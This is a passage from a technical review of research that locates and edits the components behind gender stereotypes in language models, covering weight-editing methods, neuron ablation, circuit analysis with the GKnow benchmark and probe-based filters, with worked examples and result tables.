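A more direct test of location comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found the strongest effects in early MLPs at the profession and in late attention at the end of the prompt. Their method, LSDM, rewrites the output weights of the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. For each MLP, it looks for the weights W that minimise:

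‖WE − V*‖² + ‖WP − W₀P‖²

The matrix E contains the MLP's inputs for professions, and V* contains outputs that would make "he" and "she" equally likely without changing their combined probability. P contains inputs from Wikipedia text, for which the new weights should give the same outputs as the original weights, W₀. The solution is:

W = W₀ + (V* − W₀E)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose all these matrices are single numbers. The original weight is 2, the profession input is 1, its desired output is 1, and PPᵀ is 3. The weight then changes by (1 − 2) × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = −0.25, only a quarter of the way to the desired value, because ordinary text counts for more than the profession input. In a real model, profession inputs can point in different directions from ordinary inputs, so changing the outputs for professions conflicts less with preserving the outputs for ordinary text.

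On the profession prompts, LSDM reduced the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 62% to 76% in five models with about 6 to 13 billion parameters. The combined probability of the two pronouns stayed about the same in four of the models, so the edit mostly balanced the pronouns without suppressing them. GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 69.1% to 68.6% after the edit, compared with a fall to 42.9% after ordinary fine-tuning of the same number of parameters.

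However, the edit had already covered the professions in these prompts. For ten other professions, the reduction was only 31% to 38%. These tests cover only occupations, so they don't show whether the model still uses the factual gender of words like "sister".

Cai and colleagues then applied the same edit to six middle layers and six late layers. The table shows the average difference between the two pronouns in percentage points.

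| Model | Original | Early layers edited | Middle layers edited | Late layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Location clearly matters for this edit, although early layers have only a small advantage over middle layers in Llama-13B. But LSDM calculates its changes from activations at the profession word, and changes there in late layers may no longer affect the pronoun, as in Vig and colleagues' neuron experiments. DAMA, which works on activations at the end of the prompt, reduces bias by editing later layers. The best location therefore depends on the edit, and success in one region doesn't show that the model stores the stereotype only there.

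Research on factual knowledge gives another reason for caution. Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Chintam and colleagues, found that tracing where a model stores a fact doesn't predict where an edit to that fact will succeed.

### Do the edits work on newer models?

DAMA did badly when Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) independently tested it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in *LFTF*. They measured the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts about a profession, where a lower score is better. They also used prompts containing "his" or "her", where a higher score means that the model more strongly favours the matching pronoun. The table gives results for the shortest profession prompts, along with accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

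| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No gender cue | With "his" or "her" | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.282 | 0.532 | 72.4% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 0.165 | 0.583 | 72.4% |
| DAMA | 0.455 | 0.786 | 71.4% |
| All weights trained | 0.012 | 0.007 | 73.0% |
| Last layer trained (LFTF) | 0.102 | 0.670 | 71.4% |

DAMA raised both scores, as we would expect if it made gendered pronouns more likely in general. That is the opposite of its effect in the LLaMA examples. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose DAMA's settings for LLaMA, so unsuitable settings might explain part of the failure. Training all the weights nearly eliminated the bias, but the model also stopped using "his" and "her" to choose a pronoun. A simple instruction reduced bias by about 40% without changing any weights.

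Qin and colleagues' own method, LFTF, selects one layer and trains only that layer. To choose it, they measure how much each layer changes the vector at the end of a profession prompt:

score = 1 − cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer

The last layer had the highest score in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. A layer could score highly without doing anything related to gender, so a high score is weak evidence that the layer causes the bias.

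Training that layer reduced bias, but Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 50.2% to 36.9%. In an example about a nurse, Llama 3 8B gave "he" a probability of 4.8% and "she" 50.2% before the training. Afterwards, the probabilities were 50.1% and 49.8%, which left about 0.1% for "they" and all other words combined.

Qin and colleagues also tested MEMIT and three other editing methods on Llama-3.2-3B. In their nurse example, these methods reversed the stereotype, reducing "she" from 53% to 0% and raising "he" from 2% to 100%. The edited models also ignored "his" and "her". The researchers attribute this to the methods being designed to replace one answer with another, so the result doesn't show that the edits were in the wrong place.

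*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. One method it tests is BiasEdit, which trains small networks to generate weight changes that give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions equal probability. For consistency, the researchers edited the second-to-last layer of every model rather than choosing a location for each one.

### Does later training move the bias?

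Developers usually turn a pre-trained model into an assistant with further training, known as post-training. If post-training moved the components behind a stereotype, researchers would have to locate them again. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They added noise to the words naming the group that a sentence describes, then restored activations at one position and layer at a time.

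The same positions and layers mattered in the pre-trained and post-trained models. Activations from the pre-trained model restored about as much of the post-trained model's bias as the post-trained model's own activations did, and vice versa. This suggests a location found in a pre-trained model could still be useful after post-training, though the researchers didn't edit any weights to test this.

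In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to take place during pre-training. But ordinary post-training isn't designed to remove gender bias, so a targeted edit could still work where post-training failed. Changing the pre-training data can have mixed effects. In a comparison of models trained on different data, leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both bias tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

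## Can stereotyping be switched off without damaging knowledge of gender?

An ideal edit would stop a model from preferring "she" after "nurse" but keep its preference for "she" after "sister". Retraining the model or rewriting its weights usually weakened both preferences. Some researchers instead look for individual neurons that produce the stereotype and set their activations to zero, which requires no training and changes very little of the model.

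### Neurons that widen the gap between "female" and "male"

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, did this in three gap-filling models: BERT, RoBERTa and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text that counters stereotypes. Their prompts pair a personal quality with a question about gender, as in "The Gender of this lonely person is [gap]". For each MLP neuron with activation w, they calculated:

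score = w × average slope of |p("female") − p("male")| as the activation rises from 0 to w

The score estimates how much the gap between the two words would shrink if the neuron were set to zero. If the gap is normally 0.30 and falls to 0.22 with the neuron at zero, the score is about 0.08. The researchers then set to zero every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest score. In BERT, an average of only 1.09 neurons met this threshold for gender.

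For negative adjectives such as "lonely", silencing the selected neurons in FairBERTa narrowed the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing random neurons had little effect.

The researchers also used StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model compares a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. The table shows results before and after the edit. A model with no overall preference would choose the stereotyped sentence over the anti-stereotyped one 50% of the time.

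| Model | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers a meaningful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9%, 52.8% | 87.3%, 86.6% |
| RoBERTa | 62.5%, 57.4% | 91.7%, 91.4% |
| FairBERTa | 58.6%, 53.4% | 91.9%, 91.1% |

Scoring neurons by the gap was essential. When the researchers instead removed neurons that supported either word separately, RoBERTa ranked the meaningful sentence higher only 30.6% of the time.

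These are good results for such a small edit, but Liu and colleagues don't report them separately for gender. The number of selected neurons is also a poor measure of how biased a model is, because the selection threshold depends on the highest score, so the top-scoring neuron always passes. Across all types of bias, FairBERTa had almost as many selected neurons as RoBERTa (10.06 and 10.35 on average), although it chose the stereotype less often.

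None of the prompts specifies the person's gender. A prompt such as "The gender of this kind woman is" would have shown whether removing the neurons also impairs the model's factual knowledge of gender.

### Neurons that affect everything

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) studied five left-to-right models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They traced how "The nurse is a" leads to "woman" and "The guard is a" leads to "man" in Llama-7B. They count single dimensions inside attention heads as neurons, along with the usual MLP neurons.

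One MLP neuron in layer 20, which the researchers call a gender neuron, had an activation of 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. A positive activation makes "herself", "mother" and "woman" more likely and "himself", "son" and "father" less likely. Because the neuron promotes words that are gendered by definition, it may well help the model with "sister" too.

They also found two neurons in layer 2 that respond to the marker at the start of the text, which comes before any word that could suggest a gender. Both ranked among the ten most important neurons for gender bias, but setting them to zero reduced accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. A neuron that ranks high for gender bias therefore isn't necessarily specific to gender.

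To avoid removing such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou chose 50 in three steps:

1. Select 150 candidates: the 50 MLP neurons and 50 attention neurons that contribute most directly to the gendered word, and 50 earlier MLP neurons that feed into those attention neurons.
2. Exclude neurons that matter mainly at the start marker.
3. Silence each remaining candidate separately, measure the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and choose 50 that affect the bias without harming the arithmetic.

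The table gives results before and after the edit. The StereoSet score combines the two measures above, and 100 is ideal. The WinoGender figure is the gap between the model's scores for two sentences that differ in gender, so lower is better. The last column is accuracy on easy science questions.

| Model | StereoSet | WinoGender | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5, 61.6 | 0.95, 0.81 | 70.7%, 70.5% |
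| Llama2-7B | 58.9, 58.9 | 1.02, 0.84 | 70.2%, 69.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1, 61.0 | 1.16, 1.05 | 73.2%, 72.6% |
| Llava-7B | 60.0, 60.3 | 1.17, 1.10 | 74.2%, 73.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9, 61.4 | 0.98, 0.79 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

The edit did little damage but reduced the WinoGender difference by only 6% to 19%. Fine-tuning on sentences with reversed stereotypes improved both bias scores more than the edit did in all five models, but it lowered scores on the science questions by 2 to 8 percentage points.

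When the 50 neurons were instead chosen by the size of their activations, Vicuna's WinoGender difference fell from 1.16 to 0.13, but its accuracy on the science questions also fell to 22.8%, about what random guessing would give. A model that has stopped working can therefore look almost unbiased. The researchers checked for this general damage, but they didn't check whether the model still handled factual gender correctly.

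### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

Both of these studies treat gender as a choice between male and female. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, added a third category for neutral wording, such as singular "they" and "person". They recorded MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on sentences from each category, then compared each category with the other two in three ways. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.6 on feminine sentences and 0.2 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, and is active on 60% and 40% of the tokens:

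- The difference in means, measured in standard deviations, is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.
- The difference in the log-odds of being active is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) − log(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.81.
- The relative difference in means is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 2.

The researchers combined these measures into one score and assigned a neuron to a category only if it scored highest in that category and passed a threshold. On the larger of their two datasets, most of the assigned neurons were in the first three layers.

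To test them, the researchers asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form while silencing the neurons assigned to the other two categories. The table shows the percentage-point change in each category's share of output words on the larger dataset.

| Model | Requested form | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
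| | Masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| | Neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | Feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| | Masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| | Neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Most of the changes are in the right direction but small. In 20-word sentences, a rise of 0.17 percentage points is about one extra feminine word in every 29 sentences. Neutral wording was the hardest to control. Llama 3.1 used proportionally less of it when asked for it, and neither model used more of it on the smaller dataset.

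Human ratings suggest a larger benefit. Two people judged that the outputs had the requested gender 85% and 87% of the time without the intervention, and 99% and 94% with it. One of them also judged that the outputs preserved the original meaning less often with the intervention (86%, down from 93%). The improvement in gender accuracy is hard to reconcile with such small changes in the word counts.

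You et al. present their method as a way to reduce bias and control wording. But their prompts specify which gender to write, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would stop assuming that a nurse is a woman.

### GKnow tests both kinds of gender

Each prompt in GKnow, Veloso and Schütze's benchmark, combines a gender clue with a word to predict. "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests a stereotype. In other prompts, the word to predict is the gender itself, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:".

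The benchmark uses five kinds of gender clue: pronouns, explicit words such as "woman", names, other factually gendered nouns, and stereotypes. Each prompt gives the model one kind and has it predict one of the other four. The researchers used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, and focused on predictions of pronouns and genders because the models gave very low probabilities to the expected names, nouns and occupations.

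### How EAP-IG scores connections

They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find circuits. Ordinary edge attribution patching, which Chandna and colleagues used, multiplies the change in the sending component's output by a slope measured at the receiving component on the original prompt only.

That slope can be zero even when the edge matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, gives the example of measuring the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. On the original prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the slope is zero too and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP-IG instead averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

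score = (sender's output on contrast prompt − its output on original prompt) × average slope over the blends

Veloso and Schütze used five blends, containing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original prompt. If the sender's output changes by 2.0 and the slopes are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average slope is 0.24 and the edge scores 2.0 × 0.24 = 0.48. The ordinary method would use only the last slope and score the edge 0.

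They added the highest-scoring edges in steps of 10,000 until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance. Ten thousand edges make up less than 1% of the connections in these models, and 100,000 make up less than 7%.

### Can a stereotype circuit do a factual task?

For each kind of factual clue, the table shows how faithfully the circuit found for that clue and the circuit found for stereotypes predict pronouns in Llama. The last column gives the edges the two circuits share as a percentage of all the edges in either.

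| Clue in the prompt | Its own circuit | Stereotype circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender, such as "female person" | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% |
| Name, such as "Mary" | 0.96 | 0.97 | 40% |
| Other factual noun, such as "sister" | 0.88 | 0.87 | 46% |

The stereotype circuit does the factual tasks as well as the factual circuits do, but the three factual circuits do worse on stereotype prompts, scoring 0.55, 0.71 and 0.75 compared with 0.89 for the stereotype circuit. The factual circuits also share more edges with each other (57% to 67%) than with the stereotype circuit.

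OLMo shows a weaker version of the same asymmetry. Its stereotype circuit scores 0.98 to 1.00 on the factual tasks, while its factual circuits score 0.84 to 0.91 on stereotypes. The circuits for stating a person's gender also overlap in function. In Llama, the one found for stereotypes scores 1.00 when the clue is a pronoun, although the stereotype and pronoun circuits share only 8% of their edges.

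Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypical and factual gender are severely entangled. An asymmetry between the circuits leaves some room for separating them. The stereotype circuit does better on other tasks, perhaps because it contains the factual machinery plus extra connections that link "nurse" to "female". If so, removing only those connections might weaken the stereotype. But the circuit could also do better just because it is larger.

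The contrast prompts probably also increase the overlap. The researchers replaced stereotypically female subjects such as "nurse" with factually male words, so the search also finds connections that process factual gender, as in Vig and colleagues' study.

### Removing 50 neurons

Next, the researchers looked for individual neurons using prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped person. They scored neurons much as Liu and colleagues did, but used the probability of the expected word instead of the gap between two words. They then set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero.

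The table shows results before and after removing 50. Each percentage is a share of the total probability given to three candidate answers. The third candidate is "they" or "person" in GKnow and a meaningless word in StereoSet. An asterisk marks a change that isn't statistically significant.

| Model | Test | Expected answer | Opposite answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GKnow, stereotype | 67.66%, 47.03% | 28.90%, 23.81% | 3.43%, 29.16% |
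| | GKnow, factual | 91.49%, 79.86% | 7.17%, 12.38% | 1.33%, 7.77% |
| | StereoSet | 65.26%, 62.60%* | 26.27%, 27.60%* | 8.48%, 9.80%* |
| OLMo | GKnow, stereotype | 63.66%, 56.26% | 26.62%, 31.11% | 9.72%, 12.63%* |
| | GKnow, factual | 90.07%, 82.80% | 7.95%, 13.49% | 1.98%, 3.71% |
| | StereoSet | 65.55%, 61.42% | 26.63%, 29.00%* | 7.82%, 9.58%* |

In Llama, the edit affected stereotypes more than factual gender. The expected answer lost 20.6 points on stereotype prompts and 11.6 on factual ones. The model's top choice became "they" or "person" on 30% of the stereotype prompts, where a neutral answer is welcome, but on only 5% of the factual prompts. But Llama favoured the right answer on every factual prompt before the edit and got about 10% wrong afterwards.

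In OLMo, removing 50 neurons reduced the stereotyped answer by 7.4 points and the factual answer by almost as much, 7.3 points. Removing only ten of them reduced the stereotyped answer by the same 7.4 points, but the factual answer by 4.6. Removing the other 40 therefore did more damage to factual gender without reducing the stereotype any further.

Removing 50 random neurons from Llama had no significant effect, so the selected neurons matter for gender. The size of their effect depends on the kind of ablation. When the researchers set the 50 selected neurons in OLMo to their average activations instead of zero, the expected answer fell by 13.9 points on stereotype prompts and 32.5 points on factual ones. In Llama, using average activations led to falls of 6.1 and 3.3 points, which were smaller than those from setting the neurons to zero.

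### Is the stereotype really more fragile?

Some of the difference in Llama could arise because the factual answers started with a much higher probability. As with the probability of "them" in Dang and colleagues' experiments, the same change in logits moves a probability near 90% by fewer percentage points than one near 70%.

When the two genders are compared directly, however, the edit weakened factual gender more than stereotyped gender. Before the edit, Llama gave the expected gender 2.3 times the average probability of the opposite one on stereotype prompts and 12.8 times on factual prompts. Afterwards, these ratios were 2.0 and 6.5. Most of the probability that the stereotyped answer lost went to the neutral answer rather than the opposite gender.

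*DiFair* (2023), a benchmark designed to separate bias from knowledge of gender, provides another test. A model filling in the blank in a sentence should strongly favour one gender if the sentence contains a cue to the person's gender, but not if it contains no cue. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the probabilities of male and female answers, before and after removing 50 neurons, with the reduction in brackets. All the changes are significant.

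| Test | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotype | 21.81, 7.45 (66%) | 17.09, 11.01 (36%) |
| GKnow, factual | 43.77, 18.03 (59%) | 40.01, 23.37 (42%) |
| DiFair, no gender cue | 6.48, 2.23 (66%) | 9.63, 4.78 (50%) |
| DiFair, gender cue | 45.57, 15.30 (66%) | 48.26, 26.74 (45%) |

Within each model, the gap shrank by a similar proportion whether or not the gender was factual, so the edit seems to have made the models respond less to gender in general. However, the samples are small. They include only 63 DiFair sentences without a cue and 49 with one and, judging by the percentages in the GKnow results, 80 stereotype prompts and 182 factual ones.

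A developer who used only StereoSet would see a modest improvement, with OLMo's preference for the stereotyped answer falling from 65.55% to 61.42%, but wouldn't see that the model had become worse at factual gender. *DiFair* avoids this problem by combining its scores for the two kinds of sentence into one, so a model can't do well by ignoring gender. Veloso and Schütze advise against relying on unfiltered neuron ablation alone to reduce bias.

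They didn't test Yu and Ananiadou's edit or Liu and colleagues' exact selection, either of which might do less damage to knowledge of factual gender. But the result means we can't assume those edits are selective just because reading, arithmetic or StereoSet scores hold up.

### Can researchers find neurons only for stereotypes?

Veloso and Schütze tried removing only the neurons in Llama that matter for stereotypes, while sparing those that also matter for factual gender. They chose neurons that appeared only on the list for stereotype prompts. Removing the top 50 had no useful effect, changing the stereotyped answer from 67.66% to 67.96%.

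The neurons that matter for stereotypes and for factual gender overlap too much for this approach to work well. Of the 100 neurons that mattered most for predicting a pronoun from a stereotype, 70 in Llama and 84 in OLMo were also among the top 100 for factual nouns. The overlap with the top 100 for stating a person's gender was 57 in Llama and 76 in OLMo. The neurons left after excluding the shared ones seem to have little influence.

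One OLMo neuron in layer 29 promotes "she" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "his". It is important for pronouns after names, factual nouns such as "sister", and stereotyped subjects such as "nurse". This makes sense so late in the model, which may by then mostly be turning gender into a pronoun, wherever the gender came from. A neuron that responds to "nurse" but not "sister" seems more likely in the early layers, before the model has combined stereotyped and factual gender.

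Removing late neurons can also suppress pronouns in general. When researchers removed the five OLMo neurons that mattered most for pronouns after stereotyped subjects, the number of personal pronouns in the model's lists of ten most likely predictions fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Researchers could choose more precisely which neurons to remove by adapting Yu and Ananiadou's third step, which rejected neurons whose removal damaged arithmetic. The adapted step would also reject neurons whose removal made "she" less likely after "sister". This would directly measure each neuron's effect on both gender stereotypes and knowledge of gender, although neurons that are harmless to remove one at a time could still do damage when removed together.

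### Removing directions instead of neurons

Gender information may also be spread across many neurons that have other functions, in which case removing a direction from the model's vectors could be more precise than removing whole neurons. Early methods for word embeddings removed the same gender directions from every word. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises this because a fixed change can't distinguish a stereotype from gender information that the sentence needs. Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment with names showed the same risk in a language model, where changing one direction affected both occupations and pronouns.

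Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don’t Forget About Pronouns*, made an early attempt to separate the two signals. They worked with BERT base, BERT large and ELECTRA, a smaller gap-filling model, and used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because [gap] was caring". To measure a noun's bias, they compared the model's preference with and without the noun:

bias = log(p("he") ÷ p("she")) with the noun visible − the same logarithm with the noun hidden

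Hiding the noun removes its influence but keeps the influence of the rest of the sentence, such as "was caring". The researchers then trained a probe to find where the model's vectors contain this bias and where they contain a pronoun's factual gender. The probe rotates the vectors into new coordinates and learns two weights for each coordinate, one for bias and one for factual gender. Only 18 to 80 coordinates had a bias weight above a tiny threshold.

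They tested two filters. The first replaces every coordinate that contains bias with a fixed value. The second does too, but leaves a coordinate unchanged if its weight for factual gender is larger than its weight for bias. For example, if a coordinate has a weight of 0.3 for bias and 0.8 for factual gender, the first filter removes its information and the second keeps it.

The table shows the results of filtering the last two layers. Each figure is the average squared bias of a group of nouns. Filtering should lower this figure for neutral professions such as "nurse" and keep it high for gendered nouns such as "queen".

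| Model | Version | Neutral professions | Gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Original | 0.504 | 6.177 |
| | All bias coordinates removed | 0.102 | 2.213 |
| | Factual gender protected | 0.145 | 2.965 |
| BERT large | Original | 0.099 | 1.363 |
| | All bias coordinates removed | 0.015 | 0.267 |
| | Factual gender protected | 0.020 | 0.755 |
| ELECTRA | Original | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| | All bias coordinates removed | 0.073 | 0.048 |
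| | Factual gender protected | 0.101 | 0.488 |

The most encouraging result came from BERT large, where the protective filter reduced the figure for neutral professions by 80%, almost as much as the first filter did. It reduced the figure for gendered nouns by 45%, compared with 80% for the first filter. This is better evidence than the neuron ablations provide that stereotyping can be separated from knowledge of gender, though the model still lost a substantial part of its factual signal.

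The researchers also asked the models to fill in pronouns in paragraphs that usually name the person. With the protective filter applied to two layers, BERT large's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.9% to 78.5%, and ELECTRA's rose from 65.2% to 69.1%. BERT base's accuracy fell much more, from 73.2% to 62.0%. It dropped from 71.2% to 54.9% on female pronouns, but by only about six points on male ones.

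The professions in the bias test appear to include those used to train the probe, so the filters might work less well on other professions. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that their probe detects only information the model encodes linearly, and that later layers could recover a stereotype after a filter removes it. They therefore filtered only the last layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues later tried to protect factual gender in larger left-to-right models with 2DAMA, but it still weakened both the factual and the stereotypical gender signals.
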